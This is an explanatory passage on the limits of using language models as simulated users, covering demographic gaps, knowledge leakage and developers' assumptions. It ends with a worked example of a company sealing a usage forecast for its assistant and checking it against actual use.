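Telling a model to behave more like a person may not be enough to simulate users well. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one simulated user to reflect what they had learned about real users. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

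Simulation results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference that a company could easily mistake for an improvement in its product.

Seshadri and colleagues also found errors in both directions. On tasks where the agent had failed every time with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of this would happen anyway, because tasks chosen because the agent failed all five times will include some it failed by chance.

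The simulated users were a better substitute for some people than for others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among younger participants, the gap was also larger for Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians than for white Americans. A company could therefore get a forecast that is more accurate for people who resemble many of its staff, even if none of its developers assumed that users were like themselves.

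*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more favourable result from 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When the researchers gave simulated users profiles covering traits such as background and writing style, the simulated users' ratings of AI assistants had a correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. Simulation is therefore useful for choosing which of several versions to try on people, but the scores may still be inaccurate, since simulated users could rate every assistant too highly and still put them in roughly the right order.

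### Whose assumptions do simulated users have?

Simulation can repeat the developers' own forecast in a more convincing form. Suppose the health team writes descriptions of 20 patients, 18 of whom list all their medicines. About 90% of the simulated patients will then do so, whether the team runs a hundred conversations or a hundred thousand. The extra conversations can show how the chatbot handles such patients, but they provide no new evidence about how many real patients list all their medicines.

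Even the wording of the descriptions can matter. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites research in which wording changed the model's behaviour or strengthened stereotypes.

The model that plays the user can also draw on knowledge that the user would not have. A doctor who writes "this patient doesn't know that heartburn tablets matter" has avoided the expert blind spot herself, but the model may still mention the tablets. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage" and looks for it in 3,339 remarks that simulated pupils made to human teachers. A trainee teacher who practised on such pupils could come to expect too much of real ones.

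*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's own knowledge leaks into the people it simulates. The researchers paired obscure real things with similarly named invented ones, such as psyllium husk, a food supplement, and "Psyllyer humb". They told the simulated people they had never heard of the item, then asked them to rate it from 1 to 7.

When asked directly in a separate check, the simulated people never claimed to know the real items, but they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones. This gap appeared with all five models tested, though it is small compared with the difference of at least 2.8 points between good and bad items when the model played an expert. The real names may just sound more trustworthy, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether people who had never heard of the items would rate them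 the same way. Still, a developer can't rule out a leak by asking the simulated user what it knows.

None of these studies recorded the habits of the people who wrote the descriptions, so none of them shows that simulated users inherit those habits. A company could test this by having two teams with different habits independently describe 50 likely users each. If each team's simulated users behaved more like that team than like later customers, projection would be a likely cause.

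*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) recommends basing simulated users on real human behaviour instead of role-play. A company with no users would have to use records from a similar product or collect its own in a small trial. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. They also advise keeping the conversations used to improve a simulation separate from those used to check it.

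### Writing the forecast down

The company with the general assistant can now make a checkable forecast. Before the full release, it writes down what share of users it expects to do each of three things in the fourth week, and how it will measure those shares. It seals the forecast with the uncorrected pilot figures, and each team member notes which of the three things they do themselves. The team agrees that if more than 30% of users ask health questions, a doctor will review a sample of the answers before the company adds any health features.

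| Use | Pilot | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| Fixing code | 49% | 16% | 14% |
| Filling in forms | 8% | 17% | 15% |

The reweighted forecast was off by 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 22 for the pilot figures, so reweighting was worthwhile. For rare failures, the team should score the ratio between the forecast and actual rates rather than the difference. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 conversations is only 0.02 percentage points below an actual rate of 30, but it is too low by a factor of three.

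The figure for health questions is outside the 20% to 30% range that chance could easily explain, so the team looks for a cause. A short survey shows that 20% of users are programmers, as expected, and that 5% of programmers ask health questions, as in the pilot. But 40% of non-programmers ask them, compared with 30% in the pilot. The team correctly predicted the share of programmers but wrongly assumed that later non-programmers would resemble the early ones.

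The doctor's review goes ahead. The team adds 40 health prompts, based on what the newer users ask, to the 125 already in its set of 500. It keeps the original 500 unchanged so that it can still compare the next model with this one. It also writes down a forecast for the sixth month before anyone looks at data from the fifth.
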